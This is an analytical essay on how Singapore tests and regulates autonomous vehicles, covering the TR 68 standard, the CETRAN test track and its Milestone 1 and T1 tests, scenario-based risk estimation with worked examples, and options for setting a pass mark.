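### A parked van and a continuous line

Much of a driving handbook depends on the reader already knowing how to drive, so turning one of its sentences into a requirement that a tester can mark as pass or fail is harder than it might seem.

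In Singapore, solid or double white lines between opposing traffic mean no overtaking, according to *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a test of AI models' knowledge of local driving rules. Singapore's signs follow the British style, and the British rule on double white lines has exceptions. For example, a driver in Britain may cross a solid line to pass a stationary vehicle if it is safe to do so, according to *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021).

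Suppose that a van is parked on a two-lane street and an AV has to cross such a line to get past. The software first has to recognise what kind of line it is, and not every system can. In the same paper's tests, a BMW with a lane-change system would cross a double solid centre line because it did not distinguish between types of line.

Next, the software must determine that the van has stopped for a reason other than traffic, because overtaking a queue at a red light would be dangerous. A testable version might require that the van has not moved for ten seconds and that no signal or queue explains why.

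"Safe" is harder. Let *d* be the distance the AV travels on the wrong side of the road, *v* its speed, *u* the speed of oncoming traffic and *m* a safety margin in seconds. The AV is on the wrong side for *d*/*v* seconds, so the length of clear road it needs is

*D* = *d* + *u* × (*d*/*v*) + *u* × *m*

If the AV needs 40 m to get round the van at 20 km/h, it is exposed to oncoming traffic for 7.2 seconds. An oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 100 m in that time, and a two-second margin adds 28 m. Including the 40 m the AV itself travels, it needs to see about 168 m of clear road. Slowing to 15 km/h raises the figure to about 201 m, even though it seems more cautious.

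The rule now lets the AV cross the line only if the van meets the definition of stationary and the AV's sensors show at least *D* metres of clear road. The AV must return to its lane once it has passed the van. A tester can check each condition against the vehicle's log.

But the rule may leave the AV stuck in the rain. *Guidelines for evaluation of complex multi agent test scenarios*, a CETRAN report by Garcia Guerra and Teng (2023), states that lidar (laser ranging) and cameras can detect objects at 200 to 250 m, but that their range is much shorter in rain or fog. An AV that can see only 100 m in a tropical downpour would have to wait behind the van, with a line of buses behind it. A human driver would probably edge out and go. The handbook gives no guidance on whether waiting for 20 minutes is a pass, so the tester has to decide.

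The ten seconds and the two-second margin are illustrative, and somebody has to choose the real figures. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) faces the same problem in applying the British advice to adjust speed to the conditions. Its method sets separate speed limits for road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility, and uses the lowest. This gives a clear limit, but the paper describes it as the framework's own numerical interpretation of the rule.

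Formal rules can also hide the difficult part of following them. *LawBreaker* (2022) presents a language for writing traffic laws as specifications that software can check, and includes translations of Chinese and Singaporean law. Under a Chinese rule on junctions without traffic lights, the AV must stop until no vehicle with higher priority is ahead. The specification uses a single variable for whether such a vehicle is there. A simulator can easily supply that variable's value, but on a real road most of the work is determining whether, for example, an approaching motorcycle has priority.

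Rules can conflict, too. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) considers a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop and can avoid it only by crossing a double solid line. It ranks avoiding a collision above staying behind the line, so the car swerves. TR 68-1 also proposes a rulebook for conflicts. Ranking works well in the swerving case but is less helpful with the parked van, where the AV has to weigh a small risk of collision against blocking the street, and may never move if safety always comes first.

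### What the test centre found missing

To look for such gaps systematically, Garcia Guerra, Teng and colleagues at CETRAN, in *Behaviour Description Database for AVs in Singapore* (2023), compiled the guidelines from TR 68-1 and the two driving handbooks. This gave them a first list of guidelines missing for AVs. But they found it hard to spot conflicts or gaps without considering particular traffic situations, so they took situations from CETRAN's own assessments and proposed further guidelines for each.

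They wanted assessors and developers to agree on how an AV should behave. Without that agreement, a failed test may show only that the test centre and the developer have different ideas of correct driving. Garcia Guerra and colleagues suggest adding a set of reference situations to TR 68-1. This seems a good idea, because a developer would learn more from an agreed answer for the parked van in heavy rain than from another general principle.

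A standard probably needs general principles as well as specific rules, to cover situations that nobody has listed. France's transport infrastructure directorate, DGITM (2025), separates "simple" requirements, such as stopping at a stop sign, from "fuzzy" ones, such as merging from a side road, and regards the fuzzy ones as the real challenge in showing that an AV is safe. It points out that a broad instruction not to surprise others covers many situations that no list would include.

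### Writing a standard or adopting one

Singapore usually adopts international standards. Enterprise Singapore's *Work Programme for the Development of Singapore Standards* (2025) lists many "identical adoptions" of international texts, on subjects from safety footwear to the management of AI systems. For AVs, Singapore could have relied on two ISO standards and two UN regulations, but they cover different problems from TR 68-1.

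ISO 26262, on functional safety, covers hazards from electrical and electronic faults, such as a failed brake controller, while ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. In 2021, a Waymo vehicle that would have passed a check for broken parts misread a row of traffic cones, tried to drive into the closed lane and blocked traffic. Garcia Guerra and Teng use the case to show how poorly a machine may infer what a person sees at once.

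UN Regulation 155 requires vehicle makers to manage cybersecurity, and UN Regulation 156 requires them to manage software updates. Both overlap with parts of TR 68, but neither covers driving behaviour, such as how to pass a parked van. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) treats behaviour as another type of safety, in addition to those in the two ISO standards. It reports no known requirements for how a Level 4 vehicle should behave in complex city traffic, so it works from Singapore's traffic rules.

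| | TR 68 | ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | UN R155 and R156 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to a small state | Experts' time, again at every revision | Low, since others write the text | Low to write, but auditing makers takes skilled staff |
| Speed | About a year for the first edition and 17 months for the revision | Available at once, but changes need international agreement | Available at once, but changes need international agreement |
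| Local fit | Uses Singapore's roads and driving handbooks | General engineering methods | General management duties |
| Access | On sale, and free to read in Singapore's public libraries | On sale | Free online |

It makes sense for small states to adopt international standards for electronics, cybersecurity and software updates, and to write their own for driving behaviour. A brake controller fails in much the same way everywhere, and a foreign supplier may already have the required evidence from its home market. Driving behaviour depends on road rules and on weather such as tropical rain, which vary by country. TR 68 partly follows this division, since Part 3 builds on existing cybersecurity standards.

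Singapore also had few existing standards for driving behaviour to adopt when it started. ISO noted that, as of November 2021, no other published national or international standard covered the basic behaviour and safety of AVs on public roads. Singapore took part in ISO's work, so this assessment is not fully independent. The 2026 UN rules now offer an alternative for much of the safety management, but they do not define a competent driver.

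Public access matters more for Part 1 than for the other parts. A cyclist who wants to know how a shuttle should overtake has to buy the document or go to a library. Singapore could make Part 1 free at little cost, and people who share the road with AVs have a fair claim to read it.

The policy researchers Tan Si Ying and Araz Taeihagh saw Singapore's handling of AVs as regulation by experiment, and a provisional standard fits that approach. Singapore has written Technical References for other autonomous systems, including hospital robots and drones that inspect buildings. One of them, on how robots exchange data with lifts and automatic doors, became a full standard in 2025.

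The method depends on regular revision, but revisions of TR 68 have slowed. The first came within three years, while the second is still unfinished after five. The 2021 guidance on machine learning predates the driving models that researchers are now training to follow traffic rules. CETRAN published its proposals for Part 1 in 2023.

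## Building a test site and running the closed-circuit test

Singapore had no standard to test autonomous vehicles against when it opened the CETRAN test track. The first edition of TR 68 came out more than a year later. Companies already wanted to drive on public roads, and the LTA needed a way to check whether their vehicles would stop for a pedestrian.

### The track and its cameras

The track occupies about two hectares in Jurong Innovation District. Judging by the list Smart Nation Singapore (2017) issued for the opening, most of its features are meant to provoke a particular kind of failure. Stacked freight containers interrupt satellite positioning the way tower blocks do. A crank course (a series of right-angle bends) and an S-course, both familiar to Singapore's learner drivers, show whether a vehicle clips the kerb. Working traffic lights control a crossroads and a T-junction. The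 site also has bus stops with and without bays, a hump, a slope, a partly submerged stretch of road and a machine that makes rain of varying intensity. Radio beacons let vehicles and traffic lights exchange warnings.

Abbugao (2019), in *Mock skyscrapers, simulated rain at Singapore self-driving test centre*, reported that most of the vehicles on trial were not yet ready for the regular tropical downpours. The Land Transport Authority's newsletter article *Look Ma, No Hands!* (2021) says that its staged assessments include wet-weather and night-time tests, but does not specify at which stage, so a vehicle that has passed the first test may not have driven in the wet.

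Two hectares is also rather small. A square that size is about 141 m on each side, and a vehicle at 50 km/h would cross it in ten seconds. Passing a parked van on a two-lane street can take about 168 m of clear road, so CETRAN can't stage that manoeuvre with a real oncoming car unless the site has an unusually long straight. The site suits slow shuttles on district streets much better than expressway driving, which Singapore's AVs do not yet do.

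CETRAN avoids some of this with a digital twin, a virtual copy of the track. In *A hands-on approach to hands-off vehicles*, Niels de Boer, the centre's programme director, told Low that the twin can simulate vehicles emerging from junctions and children running onto the road without real-life logistics. Simulating a child is a fair way to test how the software plans its response, but it doesn't reliably show whether the cameras would have detected a real one.

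Seven 360-degree cameras cover the track and stream to a Land Transport Authority (LTA) control centre. A system called OLIVE (Autonomous Vehicle Monitoring and Evaluation System) combines the footage with data from the vehicles, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *NTU, LTA and JTC Unveil Singapore's First Autonomous Vehicle Test Centre* (2017). By 2018 the LTA was also using OLIVE to follow AVs on public roads in real time. The system lets the regulator watch tests directly instead of relying entirely on the examiners' account.

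### Who tests and who decides

The LTA and JTC, the state agency that develops industrial land, built the track with Nanyang Technological University (NTU). The university runs the centre under an agreement with the LTA that initially covered five years, as MDDI announced in 2016. The launch announcements do not give the cost or each partner's share.

CETRAN carries out each test and sends the LTA a report with a recommendation. The LTA makes the decision, and the report is only one of its criteria, according to de Boer's 2024 slides, *Main Challenges in Deploying Autonomous Fleets*. The Traffic Police, who examine human drivers, helped design the assessments. If the LTA approves a vehicle, the licence conditions can include limits on the hours and weather in which it may drive, de Boer told Verpraet in *AVT Expo Interview* (2019).

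This is an economical way for a small state to get expertise. The LTA would struggle to keep robotics engineers busy with a handful of applicants, but a university can employ them on research between tests. CETRAN also leads the technical work on TR 68, so its engineers can fix gaps in the standard that they notice on the track.

The arrangement is weaker on independence. De Boer's slides list "AV Developer support" among CETRAN's jobs, alongside testing for the Land Transport Authority (LTA). Companies may use the track for their own development. An LTA annex lists both CETRAN and Motional, an AV developer, among the experts who revised TR 68. NTU also develops AVs itself. It launched a 12-metre autonomous bus with Volvo, and de Boer told Low he was impressed that such a large vehicle could take the track's tight corners.

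A university that assesses its own bus has a conflict of interest, although nothing here shows that CETRAN has passed a vehicle it should have failed. The LTA makes the final decision, which helps, but it also wants the services to start. Publishing CETRAN's reports with the trade secrets removed would help more, because outsiders could then check whether each recommendation followed from the results.

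### Taking Milestone 1

An applicant for a road trial first files three forms with the LTA, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's guide *Singapore's autonomous vehicle vision takes shape* (2025). The applicant then has to prepare the vehicle. Developers typically tune a driving system to the roads where they first deploy it, as ComfortDelGro's *Behind Autonomous Vehicle Familiarisation* (2026) explains. The shuttles that Grab and WeRide run in Punggol needed a month and a half of training and preparation before they passed.

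The closed-circuit test, Milestone 1 (M1), consists of basic manoeuvres on the track. *How self-driving vehicles are tested before hitting the road* (Loi, 2025) describes one of those shuttles taking it on 25 September 2025. The shuttle met a person walking across a zebra crossing, a dummy jaywalker and another dummy standing in the middle of the road. M1 also tests emergency stops.

De Boer's diagram for M1 shows the vehicle holding its speed, braking and stopping, with a distance of 2 m marked, apparently the gap it should leave to the obstacle. In his diagram for the harder Milestone 2, the vehicle starts slowing earlier, as if a driver had lifted a foot from the accelerator, and then brakes more gently.

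A vehicle with speed *v* and deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. From 30 km/h, that is about 6 m under hard braking at 6 m/s² and about 17 m under gentler braking at 2 m/s². If M1 sets no limit on harsh braking, a shuttle could start braking only 8 m from the dummy and still pass, even if its passengers had to hold on.

The LTA does not appear to publish how many times a vehicle must repeat each manoeuvre, which errors count as failure or how soon a company may try again. Researchers in Michigan have published such rules for their own test. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) proposed a "Driver Licensing Test" for AVs, with field tests at Mcity, the University of Michigan's track. In the follow-up, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the testers treat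 the vehicle as a black box and run each case three times. A failure in any scenario fails the vehicle. This is less strict than it sounds, because a vehicle that fails a given case one time in ten would still have a 73% chance of three clean runs.

Passing Milestone 1 (M1) lets a company test on public roads, but only in a small area and with a safety driver on board. WeRide and Grab began driving in Punggol in mid-October 2025, about three weeks after the test that Loi watched, according to Grab (2025). According to the Land Transport Authority, a vehicle still in development must also pass Milestone 2 before it can drive in heavy traffic or through complex junctions.

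It is easy to read too much into a pass on the closed-circuit test. Neolix, a Beijing company that makes delivery vehicles, announced a pass in November 2026. *China autonomous logistics company Neolix gets nod for road testing in Singapore* (Wong, 2026) quotes a statement that the approval shows compliance with LTA requirements, including those on "genuine commercial use". Stopping for a dummy can't show that a vehicle is meant for commercial use, so the phrase presumably refers to the company's application.

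### T1, the test for public paths

Sweepers and delivery robots that use footpaths take a different test, T1, which CETRAN derived from M1. The Land Transport Authority has published more about T1 than about M1, and its *Application Form for the Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles (AVs) on Public Paths* lists 22 items that CETRAN assesses.

Some of the requirements concern driving. The machine must keep left, follow its programmed path without much swerving, turn left and right, and deal safely with still or moving obstacles. But more than half concern equipment and the operator's control over the machine. The operator must be able to take over immediately and needs two ways to stop the machine, including a physical button on it. If the remote control loses its connection, the operator must be alerted at once and able to regain control, or the machine must stop. A machine less than 75 cm tall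 should carry a flag or something similar to make it noticeable.

After T1, the LTA caps machines without passengers at 5 km/h, about walking pace, and requires an operator to stay close by at all times. Machines with passengers may travel at 10 km/h with an operator on board. Somebody walking beside a sweeper at that lower speed can probably stop it in time, so a working stop button matters more than software that can handle every pedestrian.

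The whole process takes about 12 weeks. The LTA asks the transport minister for an exemption only if the machine passes. The company can't even map the route without that exemption, so it can't use the path to prepare for the test. T1 covers only supervised machines. De Boer's slides also mention a planned T2 for unsupervised machines, due in mid-2024.

Applicants must also promise to keep confidential test documents secret. The undertaking, form AV04, has no time limit, and a breach can lead to two years in prison under the Official Secrets Act. HSF Kramer's guide mentions a form with the same number for road trials that are meant to become driverless, so similar secrecy probably applies there. The secrecy keeps the documents from researchers and the public, but it does little to stop developers from tuning a vehicle to the test, because they receive the documents.

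### Passes without a pass rate

By January 2022, CETRAN had tested and certified more than 40 vehicles for roads, or more than 50 including those for public paths, according to The Star's *Over 50 driverless vehicles approved for trials on S'pore's roads*. Only one vehicle had passed Milestone 2 by the end of March that year, according to the Ministry of Transport's *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Update on LTA's Autonomous Vehicles*. Part of the gap is probably due to demand, since a small trial with a safety driver needs only Milestone 1. The gap also suggests that Milestone 1 is a fairly low bar, which is defensible because the test still leaves a person on board.

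Neolix is the most recent company known to have passed. ComfortDelGro, a Singapore transport group, passed earlier with its first batch of vehicles and could then begin trials of five shuttles in Punggol, TechNode Global reported. It isn't clear whether CETRAN tests every vehicle in a batch or only a sample. By December 2026, 30 AVs had approval to operate, 24 of them for passenger services, according to Xinhua's *Singapore's autonomous vehicles travel 189,300 km in first 9 months of 2026* (2026). That figure counts only current vehicles, so it can't be compared directly with the total for 2022.

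The LTA does not appear to publish failures or repeat attempts, so outsiders can't calculate a pass rate. The rate would be hard to interpret anyway, because companies can practise on the track before the test, and a high rate might mean either an easy test or well-prepared applicants. It would be more useful to know how many attempts each vehicle needed and which manoeuvres caused the most trouble, and the LTA could publish both without naming anyone.

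### Larger tracks elsewhere

Other countries have built much bigger sites. Mcity covers about 13 hectares, and K-City, which the South Korean government built for AV developers, opened with about 32. ZalaZONE in Hungary has roughly 250 hectares, enough for high-speed handling tracks as well as a mock town.

These sites are mainly for research and development, and developers want as many different roads as possible. CETRAN helps developers too, but vehicles must also pass its test before driving on Singapore's roads. An examiner can manage with fewer roads, as long as every applicant's test is equally difficult. Mcity's researchers have come closest to designing an examination, but no company has to pass it before driving in Michigan. The test at Singapore's small site therefore has more legal force than any at the three larger ones, which makes it harder to justify keeping the pass mark secret.

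### What a clean run proves

A track is the right place to stage events that are too dangerous for a street. De Boer told The Business Times that he could make a dummy dash across the road, and cars on the circuit might run red lights. A vehicle that hits the dummy is clearly not ready, but a clean run is harder to interpret.

"Traditional testing cannot cover such a large number of conditions," de Boer said in GovTech's *Driverless Future Standard on Track*. The examiner can stage only the rare events that somebody has thought of. A few hired drivers on two hectares also can't reproduce the dense traffic at a busy junction, where dozens of drivers, motorcyclists and pedestrians react to one another as well as to the AV. The hired drivers would probably drive more carefully than usual, too.

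Another risk is that a developer tunes its software to the circuit, perhaps without intending to. De Boer also described the circuit as the place where "the machines do the learning". CETRAN can reconfigure the track's equipment, so it could change where and when the dummy appears, but whether it does so between applicants is not public. A good check would be to repeat a few manoeuvres on a closed street the developer has never used. If the vehicle did noticeably worse there, its result on the track would deserve less trust.

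The problem matters most on new streets. In November 2026, the LTA directed Grab to pause some testing after a vehicle testing a new route had a near miss with a schoolgirl in Punggol, according to CNA's *LTA directs Grab to pause some AV testing after near miss* (2026).

Some weaknesses would not show up on any test track. De Boer's slides give the examples of cybersecurity and machine learning, which an outside tester can't verify just by watching the vehicle drive. He argues that as the systems become more complex, the tester must also verify the developer's data and processes. Singapore would then have to rely more on documents from foreign companies, although the driving test was supposed to reduce that reliance.

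## Choosing test scenarios and setting a pass mark

A track test covers only the events its designers thought of, so an assessor needs a systematic way to choose those events and judge how much each one matters. In *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles*, researchers from TNO (a Dutch research institute), TÜV SÜD and Nanyang Technological University proposed a method for Singapore that starts from recordings of real traffic instead of an experts' list of hazards. They intended CETRAN to use it when advising the LTA.

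Scenario-based testing now has wide support, but the details are less settled. The UN's assessment framework also uses this approach but does not supply the methods or tools for carrying it out, as Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) point out in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*.

### From recorded traffic to test cases

Under the Singapore framework, assessors first review the developer's safety case, where they may find a weak point, such as a single part whose failure would disable the vehicle. Cars with sensors then record ordinary traffic. AVs would be best for this because people may drive differently around them, but at first there are too few.

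Software divides the recordings into events and activities. An event is a moment when something changes, such as a driver pressing the brake, and an activity is what happens between two events, such as slowing down. A vehicle can do only a limited number of things, so the software can recognise the activities and join them into scenarios.

A scenario category is a description in words, such as "another vehicle cuts in". A concrete scenario adds numbers, for example that a car doing 40 km/h cuts in 12 m ahead of a shuttle doing 45 km/h. De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2020) write in *Towards an Ontology for Scenario Definition for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* that a scenario should contain every event relevant to the vehicle under test, but they acknowledge that relevance is subjective. Somebody therefore has to judge what to leave out, even when working with recorded data.

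Assessors sort the scenarios with tags, each stating one fact, such as "cyclist", "junction" or "rain". In *Tagging Real-World Scenarios for the Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, De Gelder and Op den Camp (2020) arrange the tags in trees, so that an assessor can search for any vehicle or only for motorcycles. They tag lighting by the time of day and the presence of street lamps rather than by measured brightness, which can vary by a factor of 100 to 1,000 depending on where one stands under a lamp. ISO (2024) has since published ISO 34504, a standard for tagging scenarios. TNO's *New ISO 34504 provides guidance for safety assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2024) says regulators may refer to the standard in future rules.

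The assessors then describe each category by a few parameters. For a cut-in, these might be the gap and the speeds of the two vehicles. They use the recordings to estimate how likely each combination of values is. They then draw new concrete scenarios from that distribution, with extra weight on the extremes. They keep the scenarios that are critical for the AV being tested and add tests in which a component fails.

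The AV faces all of these in simulation. If it meets set thresholds, it then faces a selection of them on the track and the road. After approval, the developer uploads driving data, which adds new scenarios to the database. The Land Transport Authority's Milestone 2 has much the same components: a document review, simulation, advanced manoeuvres on the closed circuit and a road test.

### Weighting each category by how often it occurs

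Exposure is the number of times an AV can expect to meet a scenario category in an hour or a given distance. De Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios*, multiply it by the probability that an encounter causes an injury. Adding up the categories gives the total risk:

*R* = *e*₁*p*₁ + *e*₂*p*₂ + … + *e*ₙ*p*ₙ

Here *e* is a category's exposure and *p* is its average failure probability, with each concrete scenario weighted by its likelihood. If two categories overlap, the sum counts some scenarios twice, so it gives an upper limit for the categories it includes.

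The numbers in this example are invented, and a failure means a collision that injures someone.

| Scenario category | Encounters per 1,000 km | Failure probability | Failures per 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 20 | 0.00001 | 0.0002 |
| A pedestrian steps out | 2 | 0.001 | 0.0020 |
| Total | | | 0.0022 |

This AV would injure someone about once every 455,000 km. Pedestrians step out a tenth as often as vehicles cut in, but those encounters account for 91% of the failures. Halving the probability of failure when a pedestrian steps out would reduce total failures by 45%, compared with less than 5% for cut-ins.

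Exposure in real driving varies a good deal. Op den Camp, de Gelder and Broos, in *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough for Deployment*, report 6,316 cut-ins in more than 110,000 km of European highway driving, or about 57 per 1,000 km.

De Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues tried the method on a model of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead while a human driver stays ready to take over. They measured how often each situation arose during 63 hours of driving on a single 50 km route. The car ahead braked 20.6 times an hour, and another vehicle cut in 4.7 times an hour. But cut-ins carried about three times the risk, with one moderate or worse injury per 57,000 hours of driving, compared with one per 175,000 hours for braking. The simulated driver usually prevented harm when the car ahead braked but could rarely do so after a cut-in.

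Without the driver, the order reverses, and braking by the car ahead becomes more dangerous than cut-ins. On the study's figures, it would cause an injury about every 4,300 hours, making it some 13 times as dangerous. Cruise control isn't meant to drive alone, so these figures don't predict the risks of AVs. They do suggest that an assessor should recalculate the risks before an operator leaves the vehicle, because the most dangerous category may change.

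Road conditions can matter as much. When the researchers limited the car's braking, as a slippery road might, the risk from a braking car ahead rose about 50-fold. An assessor could multiply this higher risk by the share of time that the road is slippery, but only if people drove the same way on wet roads as on dry ones. They may well drive differently in Singapore's downpours, so wet-weather driving probably needs its own recordings.

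### Estimating a rare failure

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability is Monte Carlo simulation, in which the assessor draws scenarios at random from the estimated distribution and counts the crashes. This works badly for rare failures. If the AV fails in one cut-in out of 100,000, then 10,000 simulations would most likely contain no crash. Estimating the probability to within about 10% would take about ten million simulations.

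*From the Lab to the Street* (2017) argues that testing only the worst cases does not measure the risk in real traffic. Op den Camp and colleagues add that a situation that is routine for one AV may be critical for another with a different design, so nobody can identify all the critical cases beforehand.

Importance sampling is a compromise. The assessor draws dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and corrects for this afterwards:

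*p* ≈ (1/*N*) × the sum of *R*(*x*) × *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*) over all *N* simulations

*R*(*x*) is 1 if scenario *x* ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't, *f* is the probability density of the scenario in real traffic, and *g* is the density the assessor draws from. If the assessor draws a very short gap 100 times as often as it occurs on the road, each crash at that gap counts as a hundredth of a crash. In the cruise control study, the researchers first ran 10,000 ordinary simulations and picked the 200 with the shortest time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. They then concentrated the next round on scenarios like those.

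The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of *f*, and crashes happen at the extremes, where there are the fewest recordings. *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2025) shows how much the estimate matters. It uses 2,916 cut-ins from German motorways to estimate the distribution in two ways. Kernel density estimation places a smooth bump over each recorded scenario and adds the bumps together. Normalizing flows use a neural network to reshape a simple distribution until it fits the data.

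For the same simulated driver, the first method gave a collision probability about 40 times as high as the second. Normalizing flows fitted the data better overall but no better at the extremes. Nobody knows the true probability, so the researchers could not say which estimate was closer.

An error of that size would make many pass marks meaningless. If the invented pedestrian figure were 40 times too high, the AV's true rate would be one failure per 4 million km instead of one per 455,000 km. De Gelder and Op den Camp write in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* that the parameters chosen to describe a scenario also significantly affect the result. A regulator should therefore fix both the parameters and the estimation method before it sees any results, so that a developer can't choose the combination that makes its AV look safest.

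In the 2025 comparison, both methods gave higher collision estimates when they had less data, so a small state with few recordings would tend to overestimate the risk. That is safer than underestimating it, but it could keep a good shuttle off the road.

### Dividing the work between developer and assessor

Simulating an AV requires a model of it, which a developer is unlikely to hand over. *Procedure for the Safety Assessment of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Real-World Scenarios* (De Gelder and Op den Camp, 2020) therefore lets the developer run most of the tests. The developer proposes a list of tests, the assessor checks it for gaps, and the developer then runs the tests in its own simulator. To protect its secrets, the developer reports only a rating of fail, acceptable, fair or good for each test.

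The assessor repeats some tests with the real vehicle, including those for which the developer has no result, those whose results look inconsistent, and some chosen as spot checks. An AV that fails only in poor light might still get approval to drive between sunrise and sunset. A result that is merely acceptable counts as a "non-conformity" and takes up to three points off a starting score of, say, 100, so an AV that barely passes many tests can still fail overall.

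The procedure seems too lenient when the assessor gets a worse result than the developer reported, since this too counts only as a non-conformity. The developer's other ratings may come from the same simulator, so the discrepancy casts doubt on all of them. Pausing the assessment until someone explains the discrepancy would make more sense.

The number of spot checks also matters. If one rating in ten were too generous, five random checks would have a 41% chance of including at least one such rating, and twenty would have an 88% chance.

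### Four candidate pass marks

Matching the safety of an average driver is the easiest pass mark to explain. De Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues express risk as injuries per hour partly so that authorities can compare it with crash statistics. The comparison requires reliable records of crashes and distances driven on similar roads. An average driver is a fairly low standard, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. The researchers cite a suggestion that the public would want AVs to be four to five times as safe as human drivers.

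A related French principle requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. Engineers then divide a safety target for the whole system among its functions (DGITM, 2022). For the Punggol shuttles, the existing system is arguably the public bus, which may be harder to match than an average car.

Positive risk balance requires an AV to cause fewer injuries and deaths than a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver, as Op den Camp and de Gelder explain. This is stricter than comparing the AV with all cars on the road, because a modern car may brake by itself in an emergency. The regulator needs crash data that separate new vehicles from old ones and minor injuries from serious ones.

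European and UN rules favour comparing automated vehicles with a competent and careful driver. The EU's rules for driverless vehicles refer to a "competent and carefully driven manual vehicle". UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, forbids collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and uses a simulated skilled and attentive driver to determine which collisions are preventable. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) quantify both terms in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*.

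To define "foreseeable", they choose a range of parameter values wide enough that an AV meets scenarios outside it at no more than a set rate. If cut-ins occur five times an hour and the set rate is one per 1,000 hours, the range excludes only the most extreme one in every 5,000 cut-ins. To define "preventable", they simulate a skilled driver in the same scenario many times and record how often that driver avoids the collision. Waymo, an American robotaxi company, uses a similar reference driver, who is sober and watching the road.

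This pass mark suits a small state because it requires a distribution of scenarios and a believable model of a good driver rather than a long crash history. Good models are still scarce. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe a study in which expert assessors rated people's driving to define competence, but so far the study covers only keeping a distance on highways.

The last candidate is a fixed failure rate. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes a maximum rate for each level of injury, which no scenario category may exceed. Testers need to know the exposure to every category and the probability of each concrete scenario within it, but they don't need data on human drivers. Someone still has to choose the maximum rates and justify them publicly.

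The AV from the earlier example would get different verdicts under the four pass marks. The limits here are also invented.

| Pass mark | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | One injury per 400,000 km | Passes, at one per 455,000 km |
| Positive risk balance | One injury per 600,000 km | Fails |
| Competent and careful driver | Hits one in 5,000 pedestrians who step out | Fails, at one in 1,000 |
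| Fixed rate | 0.001 failures per 1,000 km in any category | Fails on pedestrians, at 0.002 |

An AV that fails a fixed limit on the failure rate in one category could pass if the assessor divided that category. For example, if the assessor split the pedestrian category evenly into day and night, each half would produce 0.001 failures per 1,000 km, and the same AV would pass. The test therefore needs a limit on the total failure rate as well as one for each category.

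Comparisons of total risk have a different flaw, because very good performance in one kind of traffic can offset poor performance around pedestrians. A sensible pass mark for a small state would require competent driving in each category and cap total risk.

Singapore's published criteria are not very similar to any of these. According to the Ministry of Transport, an AV must cover "sufficient distance" on its actual route without the safety operator intervening, handle various traffic scenarios there and meet measures of public acceptance. Interventions are easy to count, but their number depends on the operator's caution as well as the AV's skill.

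### Scenarios nobody recorded

Coverage is how well a set of scenarios represents the ODD. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) measure it in several ways. For example, they check whether every relevant tag appears often enough in every category, and they calculate the share of recorded moments that fall into at least one category.

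In more than 40,000 km of German motorway data, ten scenario categories covered about 75% of the moments. Adding a reasonable category for having no vehicle ahead would have raised this to 100%. But a perfect score means only that the categories describe the recordings, which may still not include the events that matter.

The risk formula gives an unrecorded event an exposure of zero, which can be a serious mistake. If 10,000 km of recordings contain no case of a child running out from behind a bus, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of such cases is still about 0.3 per 1,000 km. An AV that failed in half of them would have up to 0.15 failures per 1,000 km, almost 70 times the total in the invented example.

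*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) calls this kind of doubt "assurance uncertainty", meaning uncertainty about how much confidence a safety claim deserves. More recording slowly reduces this uncertainty.

Waymo, by contrast, keeps adding scenarios to its test library and does not weight them by how often they occur, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). It therefore can't use these tests to estimate an overall crash rate, but the tests still include rare events that weighting could effectively exclude. A regulator could use weighted scenarios to estimate risk and also require every AV to handle an unweighted list of dangerous events.

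That list should include scenes with several road users. *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems*, a French government document, notes that the scenarios in the EU's rules mostly involve the AV and one other road user. It proposes adding vehicles that hide someone from view or block the AV's manoeuvre.

Small states could also use recordings from other countries. European projects are linking separate scenario databases so that an assessor can search them all at once. Foreign data help show what can happen on the road but are less reliable for estimating how often it does. Op den Camp and colleagues found that vehicles in the Netherlands most often cut in 0.65 seconds ahead of the car behind, compared with 0.85 seconds in Germany, although they had only 161 German cases. If neighbouring countries differ, Singapore should measure how often each scenario occurs on its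 own roads.

This method is easiest to apply to a shuttle on a fixed route, because an operator can record the whole route at every hour and in all weather. The recordings are much less useful when the shuttle moves to a new district. In the cruise control study, the rate at which scenarios occurred varied, which suggests that how often a vehicle meets them depends on things like the road, the driver and the time of day.

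### Checking the simulator against the vehicle

An AV can pass a simulated test because the simulation is easier than real traffic. In TNO's cut-in studies, the other vehicle keeps a constant speed whatever the AV does. On a real street, its driver might brake, speed up or abandon the cut-in. The researchers used simple models to make their results easy to explain and reproduce, and they say that a real approval would need evidence that the simulation is realistic.

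Simulation also may not show whether real cameras would have detected a pedestrian. Op den Camp and de Gelder want developers to document how they validated the sensor models, the vehicle model and the software that selects the scenarios.

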